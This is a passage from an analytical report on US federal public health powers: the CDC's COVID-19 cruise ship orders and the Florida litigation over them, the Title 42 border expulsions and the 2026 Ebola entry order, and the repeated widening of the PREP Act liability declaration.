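
The April order made cruise lines responsible for getting their crews home without burdening public services. Each operator had seven days to put into effect a plan for testing, isolation, medical care and evacuation. Operators could not send crew home on commercial flights, so they had to charter planes or find other private transport.

More than 14,000 crew were still aboard in July. The CDC said this was because charter flights were scarce, cruise lines faced high costs, and some countries refused to let their own citizens return. The ban on commercial flights protected other travelers, but it also prolonged the confinement of crew, who had little say in it. They could fly commercially again only after their ship had gone 28 days without a case or suspected case. Until then, they had to stay in their cabins as much as possible when off duty, and could not gather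 socially or use bars or gyms.

The CDC created a 30-person unit to supervise all this and estimated that it had spent 38,000 hours on cruise ships by July 10. Most operators' plans needed two full reviews, and one needed seven rounds of revision. By then only one operator, with a single ship, had a plan that met every requirement.

The agency also found apparent breaches of its rules. Royal Caribbean had moved crew between ships without filing the required paperwork in time, and some crew it described as recovered from COVID-19 did not meet the CDC's definition. Norwegian had let crew eat four to a table and serve themselves at buffets. After two warnings, it introduced "mask patrols", which could order crew back to their cabins. An outbreak on the Disney Wonder lasted ten weeks, with 181 confirmed cases after mid-April alone.

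From March 1 to September 28, 2020, the CDC counted 3,689 cases and 41 deaths on cruise ships within US jurisdiction. It recorded 102 outbreaks and calculated that more than 82 percent of the ships were affected. The case count is uncertain because it includes people with COVID-like symptoms who had no positive test. As of July, laboratory tests had confirmed only 958 of the 2,973 reported cases. The count probably also missed many infected people who never felt ill.

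Testing could also miss infections. One crew member tested negative at home, flew to the United States and went straight into quarantine in a private cabin. About nine hours later, colleagues making a routine temperature check found him dead, and a test then showed he had the virus.

### The Conditional Sailing Order

By the autumn of 2020 the CDC had to decide how cruises could resume. It had asked for public comments in July and received nearly 13,000. About three-quarters supported a return to cruising, though most of those wanted stronger health measures first. In its *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements* (2020), the agency chose to let each ship return once its operator had shown that it could manage an outbreak, rejecting both an unrestricted restart and a further ban.

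Operators first had to set up laboratory testing for crew. They then needed written agreements with each port they planned to use, covering hospital care, quarantine housing and the number of ships that could dock at once. Next, they had to run a simulated voyage, with volunteers in place of paying passengers, to test the ship's precautions. An operator that succeeded could apply, at least 60 days before it wanted to sail, for a certificate to run cruises of up to seven days. The CDC could change the requirements at any stage.

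The CDC justified this supervision partly on economic grounds. It argued that passengers could not judge how well a ship's precautions protected them, especially when infected people might have no symptoms, so competition alone would not make ships safe. This is a reasonable argument for inspection, but it also applies to hotels and casinos, to which the CDC gave only recommendations.

The restart then stalled because the CDC had not yet written the requirements that operators had to meet. The agency took until April 2, 2021, five months, to issue instructions on port agreements. Two weeks earlier, a senator had asked the CDC director when the test voyages would begin. The director could not say, and replied that other parts of the government were also involved in the decision. Instructions for the test voyages followed on May 5. By then the CDC had decided that a ship could skip the test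 voyage if 98 percent of its crew and 95 percent of its passengers were fully vaccinated. On June 4, only two of about 59 eligible ships had certificates, and both had used the vaccination option.

### Florida v. Becerra

Florida sued on April 8, six days after the CDC issued its instructions on port agreements. No cruise line joined the suit. On June 18, in *State of Florida v. Xavier Becerra, et al* (2021), Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the state would probably win and ordered the CDC to stop enforcing the Conditional Sailing Order in Florida. The No Sail Order had expired more than seven months earlier, so its legality was not directly at issue.

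Merryday based his ruling mainly on the wording of Section 361. The government argued that the section's opening sentence gave the CDC broad power and that "other measures" meant whatever the agency judged necessary. Merryday held that the section's list of measures, which includes inspection, fumigation and disinfection, limited the CDC to similar measures, since otherwise Congress would have had no reason to write the list. He also thought Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to let the CDC control a multibillion-dollar industry.

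He thought history supported the same conclusion. Nineteenth-century quarantine officers usually held a ship only for a disease's incubation period, between five and 20 days. The CDC and its predecessors had never held a whole fleet, or any ship for more than 15 months. The closest precedent the government offered was a ban on small turtles. The regulations also referred to an "arriving" ship, but many of these vessels had been in US ports for over a year.

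Merryday asked the government's lawyers where the CDC's power ended. They said the agency must find that there is a risk of the disease spreading between states or from abroad and that the measure is necessary. When he pressed them, they said the agency's legal authority went "all the way to getting transmission to zero". He ruled in the alternative that if Section 361 gave the CDC that much discretion, Congress had probably unconstitutionally handed over its lawmaking power.

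The government had a better case than this suggests. Controlling ships in port is the oldest use of quarantine law, and officials have long attached conditions to a ship's permission to enter a port and operate. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence against the CDC, because earlier officials had not faced a respiratory pandemic with thousands of tourists living aboard each ship. But the government's lawyers could not name a measure that the CDC could not impose, which made its reading of the law hard to defend. In August 2021 the Supreme Court also read Section 361 narrowly when it blocked the CDC's nationwide ban on evictions.

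The judge also considered that more than half of American adults were by then fully vaccinated, and that over 400,000 people had taken cruises abroad since July 2020. A summary by the Network for Public Health Law, *State of Florida v. Becerra, et al*, reports that the court accepted all of Florida's grounds, including the claim that the CDC had failed to consider vaccines and less restrictive options. Merryday's own conclusion was more cautious. He found that, of the claims other than the one about the CDC's authority, Florida would probably win at least one, "but perhaps not all".

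He delayed the injunction until July 18 and invited the CDC to propose a narrower one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Time-Sensitive Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Administrative Stay* (2021) instead asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta to suspend the injunction. A panel of that court agreed 2–1 on July 17. Florida turned to the Supreme Court, but on July 23 the appeals court reversed itself, concluding that the CDC had not shown it was entitled to a stay. The Conditional Sailing Order became recommendations in Florida and remained binding elsewhere.

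### After the ruling

The injunction changed little aboard ships, because the major lines said they would keep following the CDC's rules in Florida voluntarily. Norwegian wanted to require vaccination, but a Florida law prohibited businesses from demanding proof of it. The company sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd et al v. Rivkees, M.D* (2021), it argued, among other things, that the Conditional Sailing Order displaced the state law, though its chief executive had complained in May that the CDC's instructions were "anything but a clear path to restarting". Norwegian won a preliminary injunction that August, which an appeals court overturned in 2022.

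The CDC judged the restart a success and, in its *Temporary Extension & Modification of Framework for Conditional Sailing Order (CSO)*, credited cruise lines with developing effective health protocols with its help. But the agency was assessing its own program, and the effects of the rules are hard to separate from those of vaccines, which arrived at the same time. The port agreements were probably the most useful part of the rules. In spring 2020, ships with sick people aboard had struggled to find a port that would take them. A year later, each ship had to arrange hospital care and quarantine housing before it sailed.

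The order expired on January 15, 2022, during the Omicron wave, about two weeks after the CDC advised people to avoid cruises even if they were vaccinated. A voluntary program replaced it, and the CDC ended that program in July 2022.

### Who bore the losses

Carnival, Royal Caribbean and Norwegian reported combined net losses of about $20 billion for 2020. Section 361 does not provide for compensation. Congress limited its emergency loans for large companies to businesses organized under US law, and the three parent companies were incorporated mainly in Panama, Liberia and Bermuda. The companies survived by raising money from investors at high cost. In April 2020, for example, Carnival borrowed $4 billion at 11.5 percent interest.

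Much of the loss fell on workers and the state of Florida. Florida told the court that it had paid about $20 million in unemployment benefits to former cruise workers since the pandemic began, compared with less than $500,000 in a normal year. It expected to lose about $82 million a year in sales tax while cruises remained shut down. A federal maritime investigation estimated that Florida's economy had lost more than $22 billion and 169,000 jobs. That estimate probably includes losses from other causes, since a separate study attributed only about 159,000 jobs in the state to the cruise industry in 2019.

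A successful lawsuit could not make up these losses. Merryday treated Florida's financial harm as irreparable because the law under which the state sued does not allow damages against the federal government. Companies could have claimed that the government had taken their property, but that argument had already failed against Pennsylvania's closure order.

The No Sail Order probably caused only a small part of the losses in 2020. Canada and Australia had closed their waters to large cruise ships, and few people wanted to board one. The cruise association kept extending its own suspension, and several lines canceled trips scheduled for well after the order's end date. The restrictions became much more costly in the spring of 2021, when vaccinated customers were ready to travel and ships were already sailing abroad.

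### Why the companies complied

The CDC reported no case of a large cruise ship defying the ban on passengers. In 2020 this was partly because most companies had already chosen to stop carrying them. Enforcement was also unusually easy. Seven operators accounted for about 95 percent of the ships covered by the April order, so the agency could speak to each of them by phone, often daily. Every ship needed a port, and the Coast Guard could deny it entry. Violations could also bring criminal penalties.

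The companies had further reasons to cooperate in 2021, when they wanted to sail and the government was stopping them. They needed certificates from the CDC, which could restrict or revoke them. They also had to persuade customers that ships were safe after months of news about outbreaks at sea, and a public fight over health rules would not have helped.

Some operators legally avoided the crew rules by leaving US waters. Of the 108 ships there when the April order took effect, only 31 remained in late September. The CDC checked 11 ships after mid-July and found that their operators were following the rules, a clear improvement on the spring. A large ship sailing with passengers is easy to detect, but the CDC had often learned how crews were eating and sleeping only from social media, photographs and the companies' own reports.

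## A health power used for border expulsions, 2020–2023

On March 20, 2020, six days after stopping the cruise ships, CDC director Robert Redfield closed the land borders to most migrants without travel documents. He used the next section of the same law, Section 362 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets health officials keep people and goods out of the country to prevent the spread of disease. Under the order, border agents expelled migrants, often within hours, without letting them apply for asylum. The policy became known as Title 42, after the part of the U.S. Code that contains the public health laws. In April 2022 the CDC concluded that public health no longer required the expulsions, but they continued for another 13 months.

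### From cholera ships to Section 362

In late summer 1892, ships from Hamburg, where cholera was killing thousands, brought infected emigrants to New York harbor. In February 1893, Congress passed a quarantine law that let the president suspend the introduction of people and property from an infected country if quarantine alone would not remove the danger. Presidents seldom used this power, but in 1929 Herbert Hoover relied on it to restrict passenger traffic from China and the Philippines after meningitis broke out on Pacific ships.

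Congress rewrote the health laws in 1944, moved the power to the surgeon general and dropped the reference to quarantine. The wording in the US Code's *Suspension of entries and imports from designated places* (1999) dates from that revision. The official must determine that a communicable disease in a foreign country poses a "serious danger" of being introduced into the United States, and that people or goods from that country increase the danger so much that public health requires a suspension.

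This trigger is more specific than the one in Section 319, but few limits apply once an official has made the finding. The suspension can last as long as the official considers necessary. Section 362 does not require a report to Congress, a hearing, compensation, or a separate emergency declaration. It also does not mention asylum, for which Congress first created a general procedure in 1980.

Section 362 requires the president to approve the regulations that put it into effect, but by 2020 this check had lost most of its value. According to footnotes in CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2020), a 1966 reorganization transferred the surgeon general's powers to the health secretary, and a later executive order also gave the secretary the president's role under the section. The secretary could therefore approve regulations that the secretary's own department had written.

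### How a quarantine law became an expulsion power

Until March 2020, the CDC's regulations under Section 362 covered only property. For people, the agency relied on quarantine and isolation. A new rule, effective March 20, let the CDC director suspend the introduction of people into the United States. The agency invited comments only after the rule took effect. It argued that quarantine was sometimes impractical, citing the cruise ships, which had taken up staff it needed elsewhere.

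Asylum law was an obstacle to expulsions, because it generally lets anyone who is physically in the country apply, however they arrived. The president can suspend the "entry" of foreign nationals under immigration law, but in 2018 courts had blocked an attempt to use that power to deny asylum to people who crossed the border illegally. In its March rule, the CDC noted that Section 362 refers to "introduction" instead, and took this to mean movement that brings a person into contact with people or property in the United States. On that reading, even after someone had crossed the Rio Grande and was in a Border Patrol station, agents could still prevent their introduction by sending them back.

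HHS issued the final version, *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2020), that September. It defined suspending the "right to introduce" people as temporarily halting the effect of any law, court order or settlement that might otherwise let them in, so a health official's finding could override the asylum statute. The rule also defined a serious danger as the probable arrival of even one contagious person, whether or not the disease was already spreading in the United States. That condition would almost always be met during a pandemic.

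Opponents argued that the "right to introduce" people belonged to shipowners and others who transported them. On this view, Section 362 let officials turn back a ship but not deport a passenger who had already landed. The law's origin in the cholera outbreak makes this reading plausible. But in March 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled in *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas*, a case brought by migrant families, that the section probably allowed expulsions. The court added that the government could not send the families to places where they were likely to face persecution or torture.

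CDC's *Notice of Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2020) announced the expulsion order, which covered people of any nationality arriving from Canada or Mexico who would otherwise be held in crowded border facilities. It exempted US citizens, permanent residents and their immediate families, members of the armed forces, and travelers with valid documents who arrived at an official crossing. Customs officers could make further exceptions with a supervisor's approval. Because the exemptions rested mainly on legal status, agents could expel migrants who had tested negative and still admit infected US citizens.

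The order was to last 30 days. The CDC extended it in April for another 30, according to LexisNexis' *Extension of CDC "Suspension of Entry" Order* (2020). In May the agency removed the end date and promised periodic reviews.

### Who wanted the order

White House officials had been looking for a way to use health law at the border before COVID-19 appeared. The New York Times reported in May 2020 that Stephen Miller, the president's chief adviser on immigration, had explored the idea in 2019, when mumps spread through immigration detention centers.

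That October, the Associated Press reported that Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's quarantine division, had refused to support the order because he saw no valid public health reason for it. According to the report, Vice President Mike Pence, who was leading the government's pandemic response, then called Redfield and told him to use the agency's powers, and Redfield signed the order. Pence's office denied that he had directed the CDC on the issue.

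The Associated Press account relied partly on unnamed officials, but later testimony supported its central point. Cetron told congressional investigators in 2022 that the proposal had come from outside the CDC and that most of the evidence at the time did not support it. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-ranking official in 2020, told them she had not seen a public health reason for the order. Their testimony shows that the agency's own specialists did not ask for the order, though it does not prove that the order had no health benefit.

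### The health case and the epidemiologists' reply

The government had reason for concern in March 2020. No vaccine or specific treatment existed, infected people could spread the virus before they felt ill, and commercial test results took three or four days. The CDC said it lacked the staff and space to quarantine everyone awaiting results. Border stations were crowded, and an outbreak in one could infect agents and fill a small local hospital.

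The agency also noted that 229 of the 474 US cases with a known source were related to travel. This was weak evidence for expelling people at the land borders, because the figure did not separate air passengers from people who had crossed from Mexico. Another 3,752 cases were still under investigation, so the known sources might not have been typical. The rule's examples of infected people walking across a land border were hypothetical.

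Dozens of public health experts asked the administration in May 2020 to withdraw the order. They pointed out that the virus was already spreading widely in the United States and that many other travelers could still cross the same borders. Officials could reduce the risk from asylum seekers with masks, distancing, testing and outdoor processing. Most had relatives or friends in the country, so officials could send them to quarantine in those homes instead of holding them in crowded cells. Expulsion also risked spreading the virus, because agents had to put people together in vehicles and holding areas before returning them.

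The CDC's argument about limited capacity was strongest in the first weeks, when tests were scarce and nobody knew how severe the outbreak would be. It became much weaker as tests and vaccines became available. In March 2021 the acting head of FEMA told Congress that fewer than 6 percent of migrants tested at the border had the virus, a lower rate than in Texas as a whole. That figure does not cover everyone who crossed, but it is little evidence that migrants were an unusual source of infection.

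There is little direct evidence on whether the expulsions reduced infections. They made border stations less crowded for the same number of arrivals, which probably prevented some cases among migrants and agents. But they also encouraged repeat crossings, which exposed agents and migrants to one another again. In March 2022, the appeals court in Washington said the order looked in some respects like "a relic from an era with no vaccines".

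### Counting the expulsions

Border authorities expelled migrants nearly 3 million times, mostly under President Biden, according to CNN's *Trump administration expected to issue public health order to restrict immigration* (2025). The number of people expelled was considerably smaller, because expulsion carried almost no legal consequences and someone sent back to Mexico in the morning could try again that night. A formal deportation, by contrast, can bar a person from returning for years and expose them to prosecution if they do.

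According to Customs and Border Protection, 7 percent of the people the Border Patrol caught in fiscal year 2019 had been caught more than once that year, compared with 27 percent in 2021. By increasing repeat attempts, the policy inflated the count of illegal crossings, which its supporters then cited as a reason to keep it.

Agents also treated groups of migrants differently for reasons that had little to do with who was likely to carry the virus. Diplomacy was one reason. For most of the period, Mexico accepted mainly its own citizens and people from Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador, so agents processed many others under ordinary immigration law. Agents expelled thousands of children traveling alone until a federal judge stopped the practice in November 2020, and the Biden administration later exempted such children. In spring 2022, officers at the California border used their power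 to make exceptions and admitted thousands of Ukrainians fleeing the Russian invasion, while people fleeing violence elsewhere remained subject to expulsion.

Migrants bore much of the harm. Human Rights First, an advocacy group that campaigned against the policy, recorded 13,000 reports of murder, torture, kidnapping, rape and other violent attacks on people blocked in or expelled to Mexico under it. The reports show that many people faced serious danger after the government turned them away, but not how many attacks would have happened without the policy.

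### The attempt to end it

Biden kept the order when he took office in January 2021, and the CDC reissued it that August. Immigration advocates had expected him to drop it, but illegal crossings were rising to record levels and officials feared that ending the expulsions would bring more.

On April 1, 2022, the CDC determined that the order was no longer necessary, given vaccines, treatments and falling case numbers. It set May 23 as the end date to give border agencies time to prepare. Republican senators held up $10 billion in COVID-19 funding to demand a vote on keeping Title 42. Several Democratic senators, including some in close races, backed a bill to delay its end.

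Arizona, Louisiana and Missouri sued, and more than 20 states eventually joined the case, *Louisiana v. CDC*. They argued that more migrants would raise their costs for health care, schools and policing. On May 20, three days before the expulsions were due to end, Judge Robert Summerhays ordered the CDC to keep the policy in place nationwide. He ruled that the agency had probably broken the law by deciding to end it without giving the public notice and a chance to comment.

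The CDC had imposed the original order without notice or comment, citing the emergency. Summerhays held that it could not skip those steps when ending the order in 2022, because it had known for months that it might do so. The distinction makes sense as administrative law, since urgency may be a weaker excuse when an agency has had time to plan. But it made the policy much harder to end than to impose, even after the CDC had found that the policy no longer served its purpose.

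Six months later, while the court order against ending the policy was still in effect, another federal judge struck the policy down as arbitrary. In *Huisha-Huisha*, decided on November 15, 2022, Judge Emmet Sullivan found that the CDC had departed without explanation from its practice of using the least restrictive means available. It had also failed to consider the harm to migrants or alternatives such as testing and outdoor processing. Sullivan gave the government until December 21 to prepare for the policy's end.

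Nineteen Republican-led states asked to join the *Huisha-Huisha* case to defend the expulsions. The appeals court refused because the states had waited too long. On December 27 the Supreme Court voted five to four to put Sullivan's ruling on hold while it considered whether the states could intervene. The expulsions continued, although the justices had not agreed to decide whether they were lawful.

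Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative appointed by President Trump, dissented, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal appointed by President Biden, joined him. Gorsuch accepted that the states might have good reason to worry about immigration, but wrote that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". He argued that courts should not prolong measures meant for one emergency just because elected officials had failed to deal with another.

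The Biden administration also used the power more than the courts required. In October 2022, six months after the CDC had tried to end the policy, the administration arranged for Mexico to accept expelled Venezuelans. In January 2023 it extended the arrangement to Cubans, Haitians and Nicaraguans. It paired these expulsions with new legal routes for people with sponsors. The combination may have been sensible migration policy, but the government was applying a disease-control order to new groups while arguing in court that public health no longer justified the order. Trump's advisers, Biden's border officials and the states suing Biden disagreed about much of immigration policy, but all found the expulsions useful for reasons unrelated to the virus.

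The order ended because its text, like that of the later cruise orders, tied it to the Section 319 public health emergency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) explains. When the emergency expired on May 11, 2023, the expulsions stopped without a new CDC decision that the states could challenge. The Supreme Court then disposed of the case as moot and never ruled on whether Section 362 authorized expulsions.

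Contrary to many predictions, illegal crossings fell sharply in the weeks after the health order ended, before reaching a new high that December. The administration had introduced strict new limits on asylum as the order ended, so the initial drop does not prove that the order was useless for controlling migration, but it does suggest that officials could have acted under immigration law sooner.

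### Plans and new uses since 2025

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials drew up plans to resume the expulsions. Internal documents described in CBS News' *Trump officials prepare plans to revive Title 42 policy to expel migrants* cited diseases such as tuberculosis. The Intercept's *Title 42 Isn’t About Public Health* (2025) called the plan a ploy to keep out asylum seekers. Tuberculosis had long been present in the United States, so it would have been hard to justify a new border closure as a way to keep the disease out. But the 2020 definition of serious danger, still in force, did not require a disease to be absent from the country.

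The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of federal policy changes, has an entry for the February 2025 reports but lists no resulting order. By then, the administration was restricting asylum under a presidential proclamation that described migration as an invasion. According to the project's *An Overview of Trump 2.0 Policies* (2025), courts had partly blocked the proclamation by November 2025, but migrants who crossed the southern border still could not get asylum. They could seek only narrower protection from being sent to a country where they would face persecution or torture. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear a case about the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up case over Trump effort to suspend asylum access*.

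The CDC used Section 362 again in May 2026, in response to Ebola. On May 18 it barred foreign nationals who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, the longest usual incubation period for the virus. No approved vaccine existed for the strain, Bundibugyo. Four days later, the CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026) removed the exemption for permanent residents (green-card holders). KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026) contrasts this with the COVID-19 order, which mainly affected undocumented migrants and asylum seekers at the land borders.

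The Ebola order is more closely tied to disease than the 2020 order was, because it selects people by where they have recently been, but it still exempts US citizens who have been in the same places. The CDC argues in its *Amended Order Under Sections 362 & 365* that keeping others out lets health workers focus on monitoring returning Americans. That could help if monitoring capacity is scarce. But the CDC also states that infected people do not spread this virus until they have symptoms, which makes monitoring after arrival a more realistic alternative than it was for COVID-19.

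In the amended order, the CDC described 30 days as the minimum it needed to assess the risk and plan a longer-term response. It had issued five continuations by October 11, according to CDC's *Order* (2026), and it issued a sixth on November 10. IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026) reports that some members of the public had asked the agency to assess travelers individually, considering exactly where they had been and for how long. The CDC replied that it lacked the staff and resources to do this easily.

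The change affecting green-card holders was due to expire on November 27, but the CDC extended it to May 25, 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026). At the time of the extension, Uganda had contained its outbreak and South Sudan had confirmed no cases, but the order still covered travelers from both countries. The CDC cited the danger of new infections arriving from the Congo, where the outbreak continued. The rule is not limited to Ebola, so while it remains in force the CDC could also exclude permanent residents over another disease on the federal quarantine list.

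## How the COVID-19 liability declaration grew, 2020–2026

The border expulsions stopped when the public health emergency expired in May 2023, but much of the immunity HHS had granted to makers and providers of COVID-19 products continued. Health Secretary Alex Azar's PREP Act declaration of March 10, 2020 is still in force. HHS has amended it twelve times, mostly to widen it. The amendments also changed who could give vaccines, a matter states normally control through professional licensing. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) includes a history of the changes.

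| Amendment | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First | April 10, 2020 | Added respirators, after Congress amended the PREP Act |
| Second | June 4, 2020 | Clarified that products limiting the harm COVID-19 might cause could qualify |
| Third | August 19, 2020 | Let pharmacists give routine childhood vaccines |
| Fourth | December 3, 2020 | Incorporated HHS legal opinions and covered some failures to act |
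| Fifth | February 2, 2021 | Let health workers licensed in other states, and doctors and nurses with lapsed licenses, give COVID-19 vaccines |
| Sixth | February 16, 2021 | Added federal staff, contractors, volunteers and uniformed services |
| Seventh | March 11, 2021 | Added dentists, veterinarians, students and others |
| Eighth | August 4, 2021 | Let pharmacy technicians and interns give adults flu vaccines |
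| Ninth | September 14, 2021 | Let pharmacy staff give COVID-19 treatments |
| Tenth | January 7, 2022 | Let pharmacists and interns give flu vaccines outside their own states |
| Eleventh | May 9, 2023 | Continued much of the immunity after the emergency, to December 31, 2024 |
| Twelfth | December 6, 2024 | Extended that immunity to December 31, 2029 |

### From immunity to licensing

HHS first used the declaration to override state licensing rules on April 8, 2020, when it authorized pharmacists to order and give COVID-19 tests, including in states that did not allow them to. In May, the department's general counsel issued an advisory opinion concluding that, while the declaration was in effect, states could not enforce a rule that "prohibits or effectively prohibits" pharmacists from testing, according to Hall Render's *PREP Act Immunity for Pharmacists Ordering COVID-19 Tests* (2020).

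The third amendment extended the same idea to vaccines against other diseases. Childhood vaccination rates had fallen during the pandemic, and Azar reasoned that other infectious diseases would spread as a result. He therefore expanded the declaration to cover diseases that COVID-19 might have caused indirectly. He also authorized pharmacists to order and give the recommended vaccines to children aged 3 to 18, and pharmacy interns to give them under supervision. The amendment, as quoted in HHS's *Advisory Opinion 20-03*, authorized this "notwithstanding any State or local scope-of-practice legal requirements", which are the rules on which tasks each health profession may perform.

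HHS replaced the state restrictions with its own conditions, so the liability declaration also came to set federal qualifications and duties for pharmacists who give vaccines. They need the vaccination training their state requires, or at least 20 hours of approved training if the state has no rule. They must also hold a current certificate in basic CPR, report vaccinations to the state's registry, and tell families why children should still see a pediatrician.

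The immunity added little for routine childhood vaccines. People injured by these vaccines could already seek compensation through the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which Congress created in 1986. The declaration grants immunity only where that program does not provide compensation, so the main effect of the third amendment was to let more people give the shots.

### Whether the Act allows the override

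The PREP Act lets the HHS secretary add "qualified persons" to those it protects, and it also limits state law. HHS argues from these two provisions that once the secretary has named pharmacists, a state cannot stop them from giving the product. The clause on state law, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *HHS Advisory Opinion Clarifies PREP Act Preemption Measures and Protection for Pharmacists*, displaces a state rule about how qualified persons give a product if the rule is "different from, or is in conflict with" a requirement under the Act. HHS treats the declaration as such a requirement.

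The wording gives HHS considerable support. If states could still forbid anyone the secretary added from acting, the power to add people would achieve much less, and it would be hard to explain why Congress mentioned qualified persons in the clause that displaces state law. HHS also claimed less than it might have, because it left in place state rules that did not effectively prevent pharmacists from acting. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the Justice Department agreed with HHS about COVID-19 tests and vaccines in *Preemption of State and Local Requirements Under a PREP Act Declaration* (2021).

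The best textual answer is that a "requirement" more naturally means a duty, such as a rule about labels or training, and a list of people who cannot be sued imposes no duty on anyone. The power to add people to the list would still be useful on this narrower reading, because it could protect volunteers or visiting nurses in a state that had relaxed its own rules. Courts also generally expect Congress to be clear when it displaces a traditional state power, and licensing health workers is one of the oldest such powers.

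HHS's case is stronger for COVID-19 vaccines than for routine childhood ones. The Act covers products that limit the harm a pandemic "might otherwise cause", and missed vaccinations are a real harm of that kind. But people also postponed cancer screening and blood pressure treatment in 2020, so the same reasoning could let a secretary override state rules on much of ordinary medicine. The Justice Department's conclusion did not extend to childhood vaccines.

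Later versions of the declaration included an even broader claim. In the twelfth amendment, Secretary Xavier Becerra wrote that Congress had "delegated to me the authority to strike the appropriate federal-state balance". Yet he recorded considering only the factor the Act requires, the desirability of encouraging the products, which is unrelated to the states' interests.

States had few ways to contest this. HHS maintained that states could not challenge the secretary's choice of qualified persons, and the Act bars courts from reviewing the declaration. A state could probably have argued in court that the Act did not displace its licensing law, since that is a question about what the statute means.

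### Legal opinions and failures to act

HHS's general counsel issued six advisory opinions on the PREP Act between April 2020 and January 2021, and most of them read the immunity broadly. In one, he concluded that the immunity protected people who reasonably but wrongly believed that they or their product was covered. In another, he concluded that private businesses could count as program planners, and that using a product as CDC guidance recommended could count as an activity authorized by a public agency.

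The Congressional Research Service describes these opinions as nonbinding. In the fourth amendment, Azar tried to give them more weight by incorporating them into the declaration and requiring readers to interpret the declaration consistently with them. Becerra kept that language in 2024. The secretary can decide what a declaration covers, but including a lawyer's reading of a statute in the declaration probably does not oblige a judge to accept that reading. Courts hearing nursing home cases soon had to decide how much weight to give the opinions.

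The fourth amendment also addressed people who did not receive a product. In Azar's example, a health worker has one dose of vaccine and two patients who want it. The worker gives it to the more vulnerable patient, and the other falls ill. Azar reasoned that withholding the dose from one patient was part of giving it to the other, so immunity could apply. This is a sensible reading when supplies are short, because rationing always leaves someone without the product.

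In January 2021 the general counsel considered the harder case of a nursing home accused of failing to provide protective equipment. The opinion treated decisions about how to allocate equipment as potentially immune. But failing to buy any might fall outside the Act if it was "not the outcome of some form of decision-making process", according to Winston & Strawn's *Advisory Opinion Clarifies Expansive PREP Act Preemption* (2021). Oddly, a home that considered buying masks and made a careless choice might therefore be immune, while one that never considered buying them might not be.

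Azar made two other changes in December 2020 that had wide practical effects. He extended immunity to some products distributed only through private channels. He also allowed health workers to order or administer COVID-19 products by telehealth for patients in states where they had no license, provided they followed the telehealth rules of a state where they could practice.

### More vaccinators, and what pharmacies achieved

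President Biden's administration used the same power more heavily. Between February 2 and March 11, 2021, Acting Secretary Norris Cochran signed three amendments to let more people give COVID-19 vaccines. They covered members of the National Guard, midwives, paramedics, dentists, optometrists and veterinarians. Medical, dental and veterinary students could vaccinate under supervision, as could retired professionals whose licenses had lapsed in the previous five years.

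Most of these groups had to complete CDC training and have an experienced vaccinator confirm that they were competent. People who had lost a license for disciplinary reasons did not qualify. States could have made similar changes themselves, but each would have had to act separately during the vaccination campaign.

In the twelfth amendment, HHS cited the role of pharmacies as a reason to keep the override. It reported that most Americans had received their COVID-19 vaccines and tests from a pharmacy, and that nearly 90 percent lived within five miles of one in 2022. Pharmacies were central to the vaccination campaign, but these figures do not measure how much the override contributed, because pharmacists in many states could already vaccinate adults under state law and the federal government was supplying pharmacies with vaccine. The override probably mattered most for technicians, interns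 and younger children, whom state rules were more likely to exclude.

There is even less evidence on whether the third amendment achieved its original purpose. HHS did not report how many routine childhood vaccinations pharmacists gave under it, or whether the children would otherwise have missed them. Pharmacists' authority to give these vaccines generally lapsed in May 2023, while their authority to give COVID-19 and flu vaccines continued.

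### Immunity after the emergency

Much of the immunity for products supplied outside federal agreements was due to end with the Section 319 emergency, unless another emergency declaration still applied. Becerra signed the eleventh amendment on May 9, 2023, two days before the emergency ended. It kept immunity in place, with or without an emergency declaration, for products with emergency authorization, licensed COVID-19 vaccines, approved tests, and the pharmacy staff who gave COVID-19 and flu vaccines.

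Becerra could do this because the PREP Act also allows a declaration when there is "a credible risk" of a future emergency. Azar had found in 2020 that COVID-19 was an emergency, and Becerra replaced that finding with one that it might become an emergency again. The two decisions of that week were legally consistent, since a disease can stop being an emergency and still risk becoming one again.

The twelfth amendment also relied on the credible-risk condition. Becerra cited continuing outbreaks, serious illness and deaths, and the need to develop and stockpile vaccines and treatments. Preparing is a sensible use of this condition, but the virus is likely to keep circulating and mutating, so it is hard to see when a secretary would have to conclude that the risk had gone.

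HHS has extended this reasoning to seasonal flu. The declaration lets pharmacy staff give flu vaccines through 2029, even where state law would forbid it. HHS argues that flu and COVID-19 infections together could overwhelm health workers. Flu vaccination may well reduce that burden, but flu returns every winter, and states can decide whether pharmacy technicians should give the shots.

A secretary can also use the same trigger narrowly. In May 2026, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. granted liability immunity for a drug to treat Andes virus, a rodent-borne hantavirus that had infected people on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) reports eight confirmed or suspected cases, including three deaths, as of May 8. The United States had brought home 18 passengers. Kennedy found a credible risk of an emergency,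 although the virus usually spreads between people only through close contact and its rodent hosts had not been found in the country.

According to The New American's *Kennedy’s Hantavirus PREP Act Declaration Reopens Emergency Powers Debate* (2026), the hantavirus declaration covered a single drug, favipiravir, and only its voluntary use under a research protocol by people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts. It ran until July 18, 2026, with one more month to wind down, compared with twelve for COVID-19. Kennedy chose these limits, since the Act would have allowed a much broader declaration on the same finding.

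### The end of emergency use declarations in 2026

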